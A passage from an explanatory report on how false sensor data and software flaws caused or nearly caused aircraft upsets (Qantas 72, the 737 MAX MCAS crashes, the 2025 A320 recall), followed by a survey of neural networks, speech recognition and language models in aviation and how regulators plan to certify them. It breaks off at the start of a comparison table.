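The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the faulty unit's air data. They received no message to do so and had no reason to connect strange speed readings with the flight controls. In December 2008, another Qantas crew encountered the same kind of fault. Airbus had issued instructions by then, and that crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds.

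Each of the A330's three main flight computers had two channels that checked each other. Separate teams had written the software for the channels, but both worked from the same flawed specification, so both channels had the flaw. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, which caused a brief mismatch. The first computer detected it, but only after commanding the pitch-down. The computers that took over used the same filter, and the nose dropped again. The system then switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection that had contributed to the first pitch-down.

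### Where the false angles came from

The faulty ADIRU probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, as if it had sent an altitude marked "angle of attack". The unit also marked the false angles as valid. Its range check ran before the mislabeling, so it could not catch the error. A later check would probably have missed it too, since the unit could legitimately report angles from −40 to +90 degrees.

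The ATSB could not establish what started the fault. It considered a software error, a hardware fault, vibration and radio interference unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have hit a chip, but there was too little evidence to confirm this or rule it out. The unit worked normally after a restart, as it had after a similar fault in 2006.

### How the flaw passed the safety checks

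Airbus introduced the flaw while correcting another. The first version of the A330/A340 filter came from the A320 and did not hold old values. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct unit on the left. Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second rule.

The safety assessment of the flight controls, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, identified the right danger, a false angle-of-attack reading that leads to a nose-down command the crew can't counteract. But the only cause it listed was two units failing in a similar way at the same time, at a calculated rate of less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had also considered spikes from one unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

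That conclusion depended on what engineers knew about spikes. Airbus knew they occurred on many flights but had seen only a few on any one flight. The ADIRU's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways its unit could fail.

The dangerous spacing becomes much more likely as spikes become more frequent. Suppose each spike lasts half a second. If two occur at random times during a five-hour flight, the chance that they have the dangerous spacing is roughly 1 in 18,000. If a faulty unit produces one spike a minute, the dangerous spacing should occur about once every two hours. Years of flights with isolated spikes were therefore weak evidence that the filter could handle frequent ones.

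Testing every possible pattern of spikes was not realistic either. The computer took 30 readings in 1.2 seconds. If each reading from one sensor can be normal or a spike, there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible sequences. Running them one after another in real time would take about 41 years, even without the other two sensors or different sizes of spike.

But engineers could have found the problem without testing them all. If they had used two half-second spikes and varied the gap between them in steps of 40 milliseconds, they would have found it within about 50 tests. The ATSB concluded that systematically examining different inputs would probably have revealed the flaw, especially if the work had concentrated on the moments when the filter switched modes. This is much easier to see in hindsight, because in 1991 nobody had identified the gap between spikes as something to test.

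Airbus removed the 1.2-second rule and added a check that rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping. It also reviewed the filters for other air data and found weaknesses in some, but these mattered only if another unit was already out of use.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated trim

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling in rare conditions. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) reports that Boeing wanted to correct this without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose when the angle of attack was too high.

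Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to pilots, took its data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after the faulty sensor was installed. That crew's defect report was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault.

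The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS did not compare the two. No filter could have fully made up for this, because a vane that is always wrong by the same amount produces a signal without spikes, and only another source can reveal the error.

MCAS trimmed the aircraft by moving the whole horizontal stabilizer on the tail. On the A330, the false command moved only the elevators, and they returned once the computed angle fell. A stabilizer stays where it is until something moves it back, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had trimmed against it. If each activation moves the stabilizer 2 degrees and the pilots reverse 1.5 degrees of that, the stabilizer is 3 degrees out of place after six rounds, which is more than any single activation moved it.

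Boeing had followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had also not examined the effect of repeated false activations. The Indonesian investigators found that the crew did not understand what was happening or know how to resolve it.

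The assumption about pilots affected how much protection the system needed, because designers rate a failure by its worst likely effect, and a more severe rating requires the failure to be less probable. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation "major", one level below the "hazardous" rating that Airbus had given a false pitch-down on the A330. "Major" is defensible if pilots correct the trim within seconds, but the aircraft can crash if they don't. In effect, Boeing was relying on pilots to react quickly when it could have used the second sensor.

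A pilot may be able to pull back within three seconds when the nose drops, but working out which system is responsible takes longer. In December 2008, a Qantas crew took 28 seconds to switch off a faulty unit, even though they had written instructions for exactly that fault.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault for the bad reading, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. They also disagreed about how much the crew's actions contributed to the crash. Under either explanation, the design of MCAS let it push the nose down repeatedly in response to one false reading.

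Authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and the FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

When two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is right, so it has to stop. That works for MCAS because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without it. However, a fault in either sensor now disables MCAS, so it will be unavailable more often. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented rate), MCAS would be lost about twice in that time, but a false activation would require both sensors to be wrong in a similar way.

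### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began a descent that nobody had commanded. The descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). US investigators later reported that the aircraft had lost about 100 feet and that 22 people on board were injured (FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*).

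Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", saying only that a significant number of aircraft might be affected. *Airbus Calls for Urgent Safety Measures After Solar Radiation Risk Found* (Aviation News, 2025) put the number at about 6,000, more than half of the A320 family in service worldwide.

The suspected part in the A320 event is the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. The event may therefore not have involved false readings from an air-data sensor, since the data could have been correct when it reached the computer and become corrupted there.

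The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to install a serviceable ELAC before further flights, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). For most aircraft, this meant replacing the ELAC's L104 software with the previous version, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines had to ground any aircraft they had not modified by 30 November (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025). EASA's reason for acting so quickly, as reproduced in a forum post by Homo Aeroportus (*EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320*, 2025), was that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

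Software can protect a computer against errors caused by radiation. Computers store numbers as ones and zeros, and a particle that hits a chip can flip one of them. An eight-digit memory cell stores the number 2 as 00000010. If the third digit from the left flips, the cell contains 00100010, which is 34. Software can keep three copies of the number and use the value that at least two of them share. It can also recalculate the number before the error does harm. The earlier version may have had protection of this kind that L104 lacked, but this is unconfirmed.

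Returning to the earlier software makes sense if the newer version introduced the weakness. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a discussion among system-safety specialists, one contributor from outside Airbus suggested that newer software could in theory be more vulnerable to flipped bits than older versions. If that is right, the A320 resembles the A330, where a change meant to improve the software also introduced the flaw.

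### How firmly the A320's cause is established

There is good evidence that the A320 pitched down without a command. The link to the ELAC is weaker, because EASA called a malfunction of that computer "a possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus (AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*). The sun's role is even less certain, because Airbus said only that radiation "may" corrupt data, not that it had done so on this flight.

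Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, disputes the solar explanation. He says that solar radiation was too weak at the time and that a cosmic ray from a distant exploded star was responsible. RadarOnline's *Airliner Attacked From Outer Space* (2026), a tabloid article, reports his view but also claims the aircraft fell thousands of feet. US investigators put the drop at about 100 feet, so the article is a poor source for the event, though Dyer's general point that cosmic rays can disturb electronics is sound.

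Either kind of particle could flip a digit, and protection against one should help against the other. The difference matters more for airlines' operations, because an airline could in principle schedule flights around solar storms, when solar radiation increases, but not around cosmic rays, which arrive all the time.

Proof that a particle caused the fault may never be available, because a flipped digit usually disappears when the computer restarts. The ATSB investigated Qantas 72 for three years and still couldn't determine whether a particle was involved. Airbus announced its recall less than a month after the JetBlue flight. It had good reason not to wait for proof, since a delay could have left thousands of aircraft with a dangerous weakness.

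### How rare these failures are

Defenders of conventional flight software can point out that the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and Qantas 72 was the only known case in which false data from one ADIRU had caused a pitch-down. That is fewer than 3.6 events per 100 million flight hours. The ADIRU fault itself had occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. Airbus also told the ATSB that modern aircraft with complex systems have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. Airbus has an interest in saying so, but the 28 million hours are strong evidence that this particular failure was very rare.

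This rate is imprecise because it is based on one event. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one event in a billion hours to one in 5 million. European certification guidance allowed a "hazardous" failure up to about once in 10 million hours, so the record is consistent with the rule but does not prove that the design met it. Airbus had set a stricter target of one in a billion. If the A330 and A340 had met that target, the chance of at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been only about 3%.

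We can also learn little about the 737 MAX from the A330 record, because one sensor was enough to activate MCAS, and redundant sensors make failures rare only if the software uses them.

Investigation helped too, because after Qantas 72 engineers could read the filter, find the 1.2-second rule and remove it from the whole fleet. Airbus also changed its guidance for designers to cover the kinds of false data the accident had revealed.

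### Limits on what the software can do

Nobody can test every input, so designers also limit how much a false input can do. On the A330, the two functions could together move the elevators only slightly more than they did on Qantas 72. The function that countered nose-up movement worked only at high speed, with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Below 500 feet, stall protection activated only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds. A faulty unit could not cause this, because the computers would reject its data after one second. When Airbus simulated a pitch-down caused by false data just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

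The 737 MAX limited each MCAS activation but had no effective limit on the total. A runtime monitor could have added up the movements and stopped MCAS when the pilots had little pitch control left. The redesign achieves much the same by allowing only one activation and leaving the pilots enough pitch control.

Tighter limits on the software's authority can make it less effective in a real stall, when it has to get the nose down and may need to overrule a pilot who is mistakenly pulling back. If the A330's computers had always let the pilot override them, the captain could have stopped the false pitch-down sooner, but a pilot who was causing a stall could have overridden them too.

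Limits that save an aircraft may not protect the people in its cabin. The JetBlue A320 lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people were injured. The main danger to passengers is sudden movement. A fastened seat belt is a simpler protection against it than filters or limits on authority, which can't prevent every sudden movement.

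## Neural networks and language models in aviation

Engineers could find and remove the faulty rule in the A330's filter, but a neural network contains no such rule. Its behavior depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts, and a weight usually means nothing by itself. Manufacturers have mainly used simulators and experimental flights to test networks that steer aircraft. Learned software is already in use on the ground, where an AI tool has advised air traffic managers across the United States since November 2026.

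### TaxiNet: a position from a picture

TaxiNet is a research neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centerline of a runway or taxiway. It uses a picture from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the runway's direction.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a small version whose input was only 128 brightness values. A simple formula turned its outputs into a steering angle:

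steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the distance from the centerline in meters, and θ is the heading error in degrees. An aircraft 2 meters off the line but pointing straight ahead steers about 1.5 degrees back towards it.

Suppose TaxiNet's developers trained it on pictures taken around noon, and a long evening shadow makes every reported distance 3 meters too high. TaxiNet will report that an aircraft exactly on the centerline is 3 meters to one side, so the aircraft will steer 2.2 degrees the other way. It will settle 3 meters to the other side of the centerline, where the reported distance is zero. TaxiNet's outputs then look perfect, so nobody could discover the error from them.

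Unfamiliar markings can have a similar effect, since a white stripe at the runway's edge resembles a centerline and fresh paint may not fully cover an old line. TaxiNet produces two precise-looking numbers for any picture, even one of a parking lot, with no indication of uncertainty. A false position of this kind comes from misreading a real picture, so it is closer to a misclassification than to a sentence invented by a language model.

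### Testing the whole steering loop

Researchers test the camera, network and steering together because each steering command changes the next picture. A network that is accurate on single pictures may still steer the aircraft off the runway.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used software to search a flight simulator for conditions in which Boeing's neural network taxiing system failed. They varied the time of day, the weather and the starting position, and checked whether the aircraft stayed within 1.5 meters of the centerline after it had time to correct its position. In some runs it strayed much further, and in others it left the runway. Retraining the network using these results removed several kinds of failure, though this kind of search can't prove that none remain.

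To get such a proof, Katz and colleagues first trained a second network to generate a runway picture for any given position and heading. Joining it to TaxiNet let them calculate the range of steering commands for every small range of positions. They then traced the aircraft's possible movements forward in time and proved that, with their small network, the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its center.

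The proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate. If that network never produces a picture of a wet runway at dusk, the proof doesn't apply to that scene. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this limit and proposed a way to measure how much of the range of plausible pictures that network covered.

Another method replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measured how often the network confused one position with another and used these rates to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway. This is much easier than analyzing every possible picture. However, it treats errors in successive pictures as unrelated once the aircraft's true position is known, when a shadow that causes an error in one picture may still be there in the next.

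A run of wrong readings can be much more likely when errors are correlated than when they are independent. Suppose 5% of readings are wrong and three wrong readings in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, any three consecutive readings will all be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. If each wrong reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, all three will be wrong about once in 25 cases.

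*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) made the proofs more precise by calculating the positions a taxiing aircraft could reach over several steps at once. The earlier method's final set of positions was 175% larger, so it could have rejected a safe controller. Both methods depend on generated pictures.

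Tests on real aircraft are harder to repeat often enough to show that failures are rare. Airbus reported in 2020 that an A350 had taken off and landed automatically using image recognition, in six test flights with five takeoffs and landings each. Even 30 perfect landings would be statistically consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far a new input differs from the training data. A simple one for TaxiNet would work as follows:

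1. Engineers run the training pictures through the network and record the values in one of its inner layers, which summarize each picture.
2. For each new picture, software calculates how far its values are from the recorded ones.
3. Engineers set an alarm threshold that, for example, 95% of ordinary pictures pass.
4. If a picture fails, the system ignores TaxiNet's position and slows the aircraft or alerts the pilot.

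Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can work well in laboratory tests. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) used a network's output scores to recognize unfamiliar pictures. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, their method accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for an earlier method. The test used small photographs of everyday objects and did not include images of runways.

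A 95% threshold would also be useless on a taxiing aircraft, because at ten pictures a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers could require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but the aircraft would travel further in the meantime.

Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs can also fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of objects and animals to estimate how probable a picture was. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on, so a detector based on those probabilities would have let the house numbers through. Later work suggests that smooth, simple pictures tend to get high probabilities, so such a detector might also fail to flag an unfamiliar image of a runway in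 fog.

A more basic limit is that the alarm detects unfamiliar pictures rather than errors in TaxiNet's position estimate. A new hangar in the background may set it off even when the estimate is correct. An edge stripe that appeared in thousands of training pictures will not set it off, even if TaxiNet mistakes the stripe for the centerline.

### Intervals that should contain the true position

Conformal prediction adds a margin to the network's answer, such as "2.0 meters left, plus or minus 0.8". It needs calibration pictures that the network was not trained on and for which engineers know the true position.

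Suppose there are 99 such pictures and the engineers want the interval to contain the true position 90% of the time. They calculate TaxiNet's error on each picture, sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest as the margin. In general, for n pictures and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the next picture comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how accurate it is. A poor network simply gets wide intervals.

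But if the next picture is taken at dusk, when errors are larger, its error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the errors follow a bell curve and triple in size, an interval designed to contain the true position 90% of the time will contain it only about 42% of the time, while the pilot still sees "plus or minus 0.8".

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using wind-tunnel data on the noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal prediction met its 90% coverage target when the test conditions matched the calibration conditions. When the researchers changed the mix of conditions, coverage fell to about 82%. Giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new conditions restored coverage. This weighting works only if engineers know or can estimate how the conditions have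 changed, and have some similar calibration cases.

Even without a change, 90% is an average across all the pictures. If 80% of the pictures show daylight and 20% show dusk, the intervals could succeed 99% of the time in daylight and 54% at dusk and still meet the target.

The method also can't practically guarantee the low failure rates that aviation requires. It needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration pictures for a failure rate of α, so a rate of one in 100,000 takes 99,999 pictures, and one in a billion takes nearly a billion. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to showing uncertainty than to proving that a dangerous failure almost never happens. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) have since applied it to networks that find runways for landing aircraft.

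### Handing control to something simpler

A runtime monitor for TaxiNet could use satellite navigation and motion sensors to follow the aircraft's position without the camera. Several times a second, it would calculate whether the aircraft could still stop before the runway's edge. If the stopping margin became too small, it would disconnect TaxiNet and apply the brakes. The monitor's short calculation and braking command are simple enough for engineers to verify, which they can't fully do for TaxiNet.

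Speed determines how early the monitor has to act. An aircraft moving at 5 meters per second and braking at 1 meter per second squared needs 12.5 meters to stop. If its heading is 10 degrees off the runway's, it drifts about 2.2 meters sideways in that distance. At twice the speed, it drifts 8.7 meters. The monitor must add the uncertainty in its position estimate to this drift, and if that uncertainty is several meters, it may stop aircraft that are in no danger.

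Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built a different kind of monitor for simulated taxiing. They found images that would lead the aircraft into danger, trained a classifier to recognize them and added a fallback controller. Their system handled failures better than monitors based on the size of TaxiNet's error or on disagreement between several networks, presumably because a small error near the edge of the runway can be more dangerous than a large one in the middle. But the classifier may miss failures unlike those it was trained on.

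Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) combined the methods in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. They used conformal prediction to set the monitor's threshold, and their controller always kept a safe plan that didn't need the camera. In a taxiing simulator, adapting this system to new conditions took far fewer images than retraining the network would have.

On Qantas 72, the backup computers had the same flaw and the handover came too late. A backup for TaxiNet therefore must not use the same camera, and the monitor must act while the aircraft still has room to stop.

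### Speech recognition on the radio

Controllers and pilots still exchange many instructions by voice. Speech recognition could record these instructions or warn when a pilot repeats one incorrectly. Researchers usually report a word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and N is the number of words actually spoken.

Speech recognition accuracy depends heavily on the recordings. *Whisper-ATC* (Van Doorn, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adapted OpenAI's speech model Whisper to air traffic control. The adapted model had a word error rate of 1.17% on clean speech from a control simulation but 13.5% on real radio recordings.

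The word error rate counts every word equally. Take the ten-word instruction "Lufthansa four five two descend flight level one two zero". If the software transcribes the level as "one one zero", the word error rate is 10% and the altitude is wrong by 1,000 feet, the usual vertical distance between aircraft. If a controller adds "good morning" and the software omits only that, the rate is higher, at 17%, but nothing important is missing. A wrong callsign may be worse than a wrong altitude, because the instruction may appear to be for another aircraft, while the intended aircraft appears to have none.

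Seven words in the example carry the callsign and altitude. If each word had an independent 1.17% chance of error, about 8% of such instructions would contain a critical mistake, and at 13.5%, about 64% would. Real errors tend to cluster in noisy transmissions, so fewer instructions would be affected, but the average error rate per word still understates how often an instruction contains a critical mistake.

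Transcription errors also make software warnings about incorrect readbacks, in which pilots repeat instructions to confirm them, less reliable. Suppose one readback in 200 is wrong, and the software has an 8% chance of making a critical error when transcribing the controller and the same chance when transcribing the pilot. In 1,000 exchanges, there would be five real mistakes and about 150 false alarms.

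Radar data can help software recognize callsigns. In *A Two-Step Approach to Leverage Contextual Data*, Nigmatulina, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues (2022) gave the software a list of nearby aircraft, which improved callsign recognition by up to 53.7 percentage points. However, if the list contains two similar callsigns, the software may choose the wrong one. The transcript is also no longer an independent check on the radar picture.

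Speech recognition models can also hallucinate. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts in their sample contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The recordings were interviews, not radio traffic. In a transcript of air traffic control radio, an invented "cleared to land" would be far more dangerous than a garbled word because it would look like a normal transmission.

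### Hard landings and a language model

Flight recorders produce numbers, which language models handle less reliably than text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, tested FlightLLM, a system meant to avoid this problem, on 704 A320 landings, 282 of them hard. FlightLLM turned measurements into phrases such as "extremely high". It also gave the language model two similar past landings, one hard and one normal, and a prediction from a conventional statistical program.

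The published percentages fit a test set of 141 flights, 56 of them with hard landings, which gives these counts:

| Method | Hard landings found, of 56 | False alarms in 85 normal landings | Flights classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDTAN, a specialist network | 44 | 16 | 113 |
| FlightLLM with DeepSeek | 36 | 6 | 115 |
| The same without the phrases | 45 | 22 | 108 |

FlightLLM's accuracy of 81.56% is the best in the comparison, but it classified only two more flights correctly than SDTAN, and it missed 20 hard landings compared with SDTAN's 12. The phrases reduced false alarms but increased misses. Xu and colleagues explain that a value just below the threshold for "extremely high" becomes "slightly high", and the model may then treat a dangerous landing as safe. The red ARMED icon in the tanker example removed uncertainty in much the same way.

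FlightLLM's hard-landing reports were right 86% of the time, but 40% of the flights in the dataset had hard landings. The researchers had selected the dataset from 37,929 flights, of which 0.74% had hard landings. If the same error rates held across all those flights, FlightLLM would find about 181 hard landings and raise some 2,700 false alarms, so only about 6% of its reports would be right. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six observed false alarms.

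An airline can find hard landings without a language model. The researchers counted a landing as hard when the recorded vertical acceleration reached 1.5 g, which ordinary software can check. The model's possible advantage is a written explanation of the cause. For the landing the researchers examined in detail, its explanation, a late and abrupt attempt to raise the nose, matched the recorded curves.

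One landing that the model classified correctly and explained well is limited evidence. The model's output also gave frequent pushing and pulling of the stick as a possible cause of large changes in vertical speed. Gusts can also cause such changes, so an instructor should check the recorded stick movements before blaming the pilot.

### Safety reports and knowledge graphs

Airlines and regulators also collect thousands of written reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. In *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis*, Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to identify human factors in such reports, including fatigue and confusion. Safety analysts had identified the same factor in 61% of the cases where ChatGPT identified one. Newer models may do better, and analysts don't always agree with each other.

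Many developers hope to stop language models from inventing information by making them answer from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items. An accident might link to an aircraft, and the aircraft to its manufacturer. In *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge graph from 68,681 US accident records. In their system, a language model turns a user's question into a database query, the database returns matching entries, and the model puts them into words.

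The researchers say that the system mitigates hallucination, but they report no hallucination rate with or without the graph. They also report that queries can be valid but incomplete, especially when a question requires following several links. A person who asks about a chain of failures may therefore get an accurate answer that leaves out part of the chain.

Their demonstration includes an unsuccessful query. A user asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles airport. The query filtered for both conditions, but the two entries it returned did not show the manufacturer or a usable location. The model abstained, though a better query might have answered the question.

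Duplicate names could cause a less visible error. The software can detect that "B737-800" and "Boeing 737-800" probably mean the same aircraft, but in this version people have to merge the names themselves. If the graph lists 60 accidents under one name and 15 under the other, a query for the first name returns only 60. The model's answer is then sourced and not hallucinated, but it omits 15 accidents.

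A knowledge graph can therefore reduce fabrication and make answers easier to trace, but it doesn't eliminate false answers. The model can still write the wrong query or add an unsupported sentence to the result, and the graph can contain errors. Iyengar and colleagues propose using language models to keep the graph up to date. If a model then extracts a false cause from an accident report, later answers will cite the graph as the source for that cause.

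Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AviationLMM* that current aviation language models, which handle only text, do not check their answers against radar tracks, sensor readings or video. They propose one model to handle all of these data types, but give no test results and list hallucination and missing inputs among the unsolved problems.

### SMART and the management of US airspace

On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) at the three main airports around Washington. Air Space Intelligence, which makes similar software for airlines, built SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The FAA then added the control centers in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami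 (Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026)). On 10 November, it extended SMART to all 22 centers that manage high-altitude traffic.

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather forecasts, airline schedules, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts hours to weeks ahead where traffic will exceed capacity, and recommends changes to routes and departure times. Specialists near Washington review each recommendation and send it to the FAA's command center. The command center passes it to local facilities, which can refuse it.

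According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, SMART is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights through the whole airspace. Controllers, not SMART, keep aircraft apart, using radar and radio. FedScoop reports that the tool's purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

Critics doubt that this separation makes SMART harmless. On the day of the launch, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes one of the airports, called on the FAA to suspend it (Common Dreams). By early October, a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). The controllers' union said it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

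House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office on 13 October to audit the software. Their letter, quoted in Head Topics' *Questions swirl around FAA’s new SMART AI system* (2026), cited its potential to "hallucinate safety-critical information". ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, had told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision", and FAA officials also stress that people review every recommendation.

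SMART probably doesn't hallucinate in the strict sense. Davis writes in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive AI and machine learning "rather than generative AI", but names no official or document as the source. The FAA's press release also describes it as predictive. A forecasting model can be wrong about how many aircraft will reach an area at 5 p.m., but it doesn't write sentences about events that never happened. Neither the FAA nor ASI appears to have published a technical description that would confirm whether SMART uses generative AI, and a later version could add a language model to explain its recommendations.

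A false forecast could still matter if, for example, an outdated staffing record showed six controllers on duty instead of four and SMART recommended sending 20 more flights through their area. The specialists in Washington would probably see the same wrong number, so their review would not be an independent check. The local supervisor would know how many controllers were on duty and could refuse, given enough time to consider the recommendation.

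The public evidence of SMART's performance is thin. The FAA says SMART helped reroute about 180 flights in the initial test, saving an average of 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel per flight. If the test ran until the national expansion, that is fewer than four flights a day. The figures don't show how many recommendations the facilities refused or how many delayed a flight.

*Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that House members have asked for SMART's safety tests, including tests of its performance in severe weather and equipment outages, and for details of an initial 90-day evaluation. The national expansion came 50 days after the launch. According to Davis, transportation officials say that phased testing, training and assessments preceded the expansion.

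Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications outage led the FAA to halt departures nationwide. Officials at first said they were looking into a possible connection with SMART (Carr, *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*). *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that government officials and ASI then said there was none. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, and faulty route recommendations would not obviously cause radio links between pilots and controllers to fail.

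### How regulators plan to certify learned software

Conventional aircraft software has to meet written requirements, and engineers trace each part of the code to one of them. For the most critical software, they also show that their tests have exercised every decision in the code. This kind of test coverage works poorly for a neural network that processes images, because the network runs almost the same multiplications and additions on every image. A single test image may exercise nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to other images.

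Regulators therefore want evidence about the training data and process as well as the code. A developer would define the conditions in which the network may operate, such as dry, marked runways in daylight, and show that the training data covers them. The developer would then test the trained network on separate data and check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

Three documents are central, and none was a binding certification rule at its latest confirmed stage.

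| Document | Purpose | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Detailed specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published in November 2025; comments closed in February 2026 |
| FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | A plan for developing methods to assess AI | Version I, published in 2024 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | A joint industry standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning | Draft |

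The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much it does. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person in a team, and Level 3 is highly autonomous. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. It builds on EASA's 2024 guidance, which developers can already use in discussions with the agency. EASA planned a further proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

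The FAA's roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The first kind is much easier to certify, because the network in service is the same one that engineers tested. The roadmap also favors starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, and relying on industry standards where possible.

ARP6983 is meant to supply much of the missing detail. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on it together since 2019. A final edition would not be law, but regulators could accept it as a way to show compliance, as they do with the existing standard for conventional software.

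These efforts would apply more directly to a system like TaxiNet than to SMART, which runs on the ground. The FAA both operates SMART and decided it was ready for national use, so an audit by the Government Accountability Office would be a more independent check.

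## What the cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards have evidence

Of the false pictures below, only the account of the Chinese ship's cargo came from generative AI.

| Case | Where the false picture entered | AI involved? | Contrary evidence | Time to decide | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
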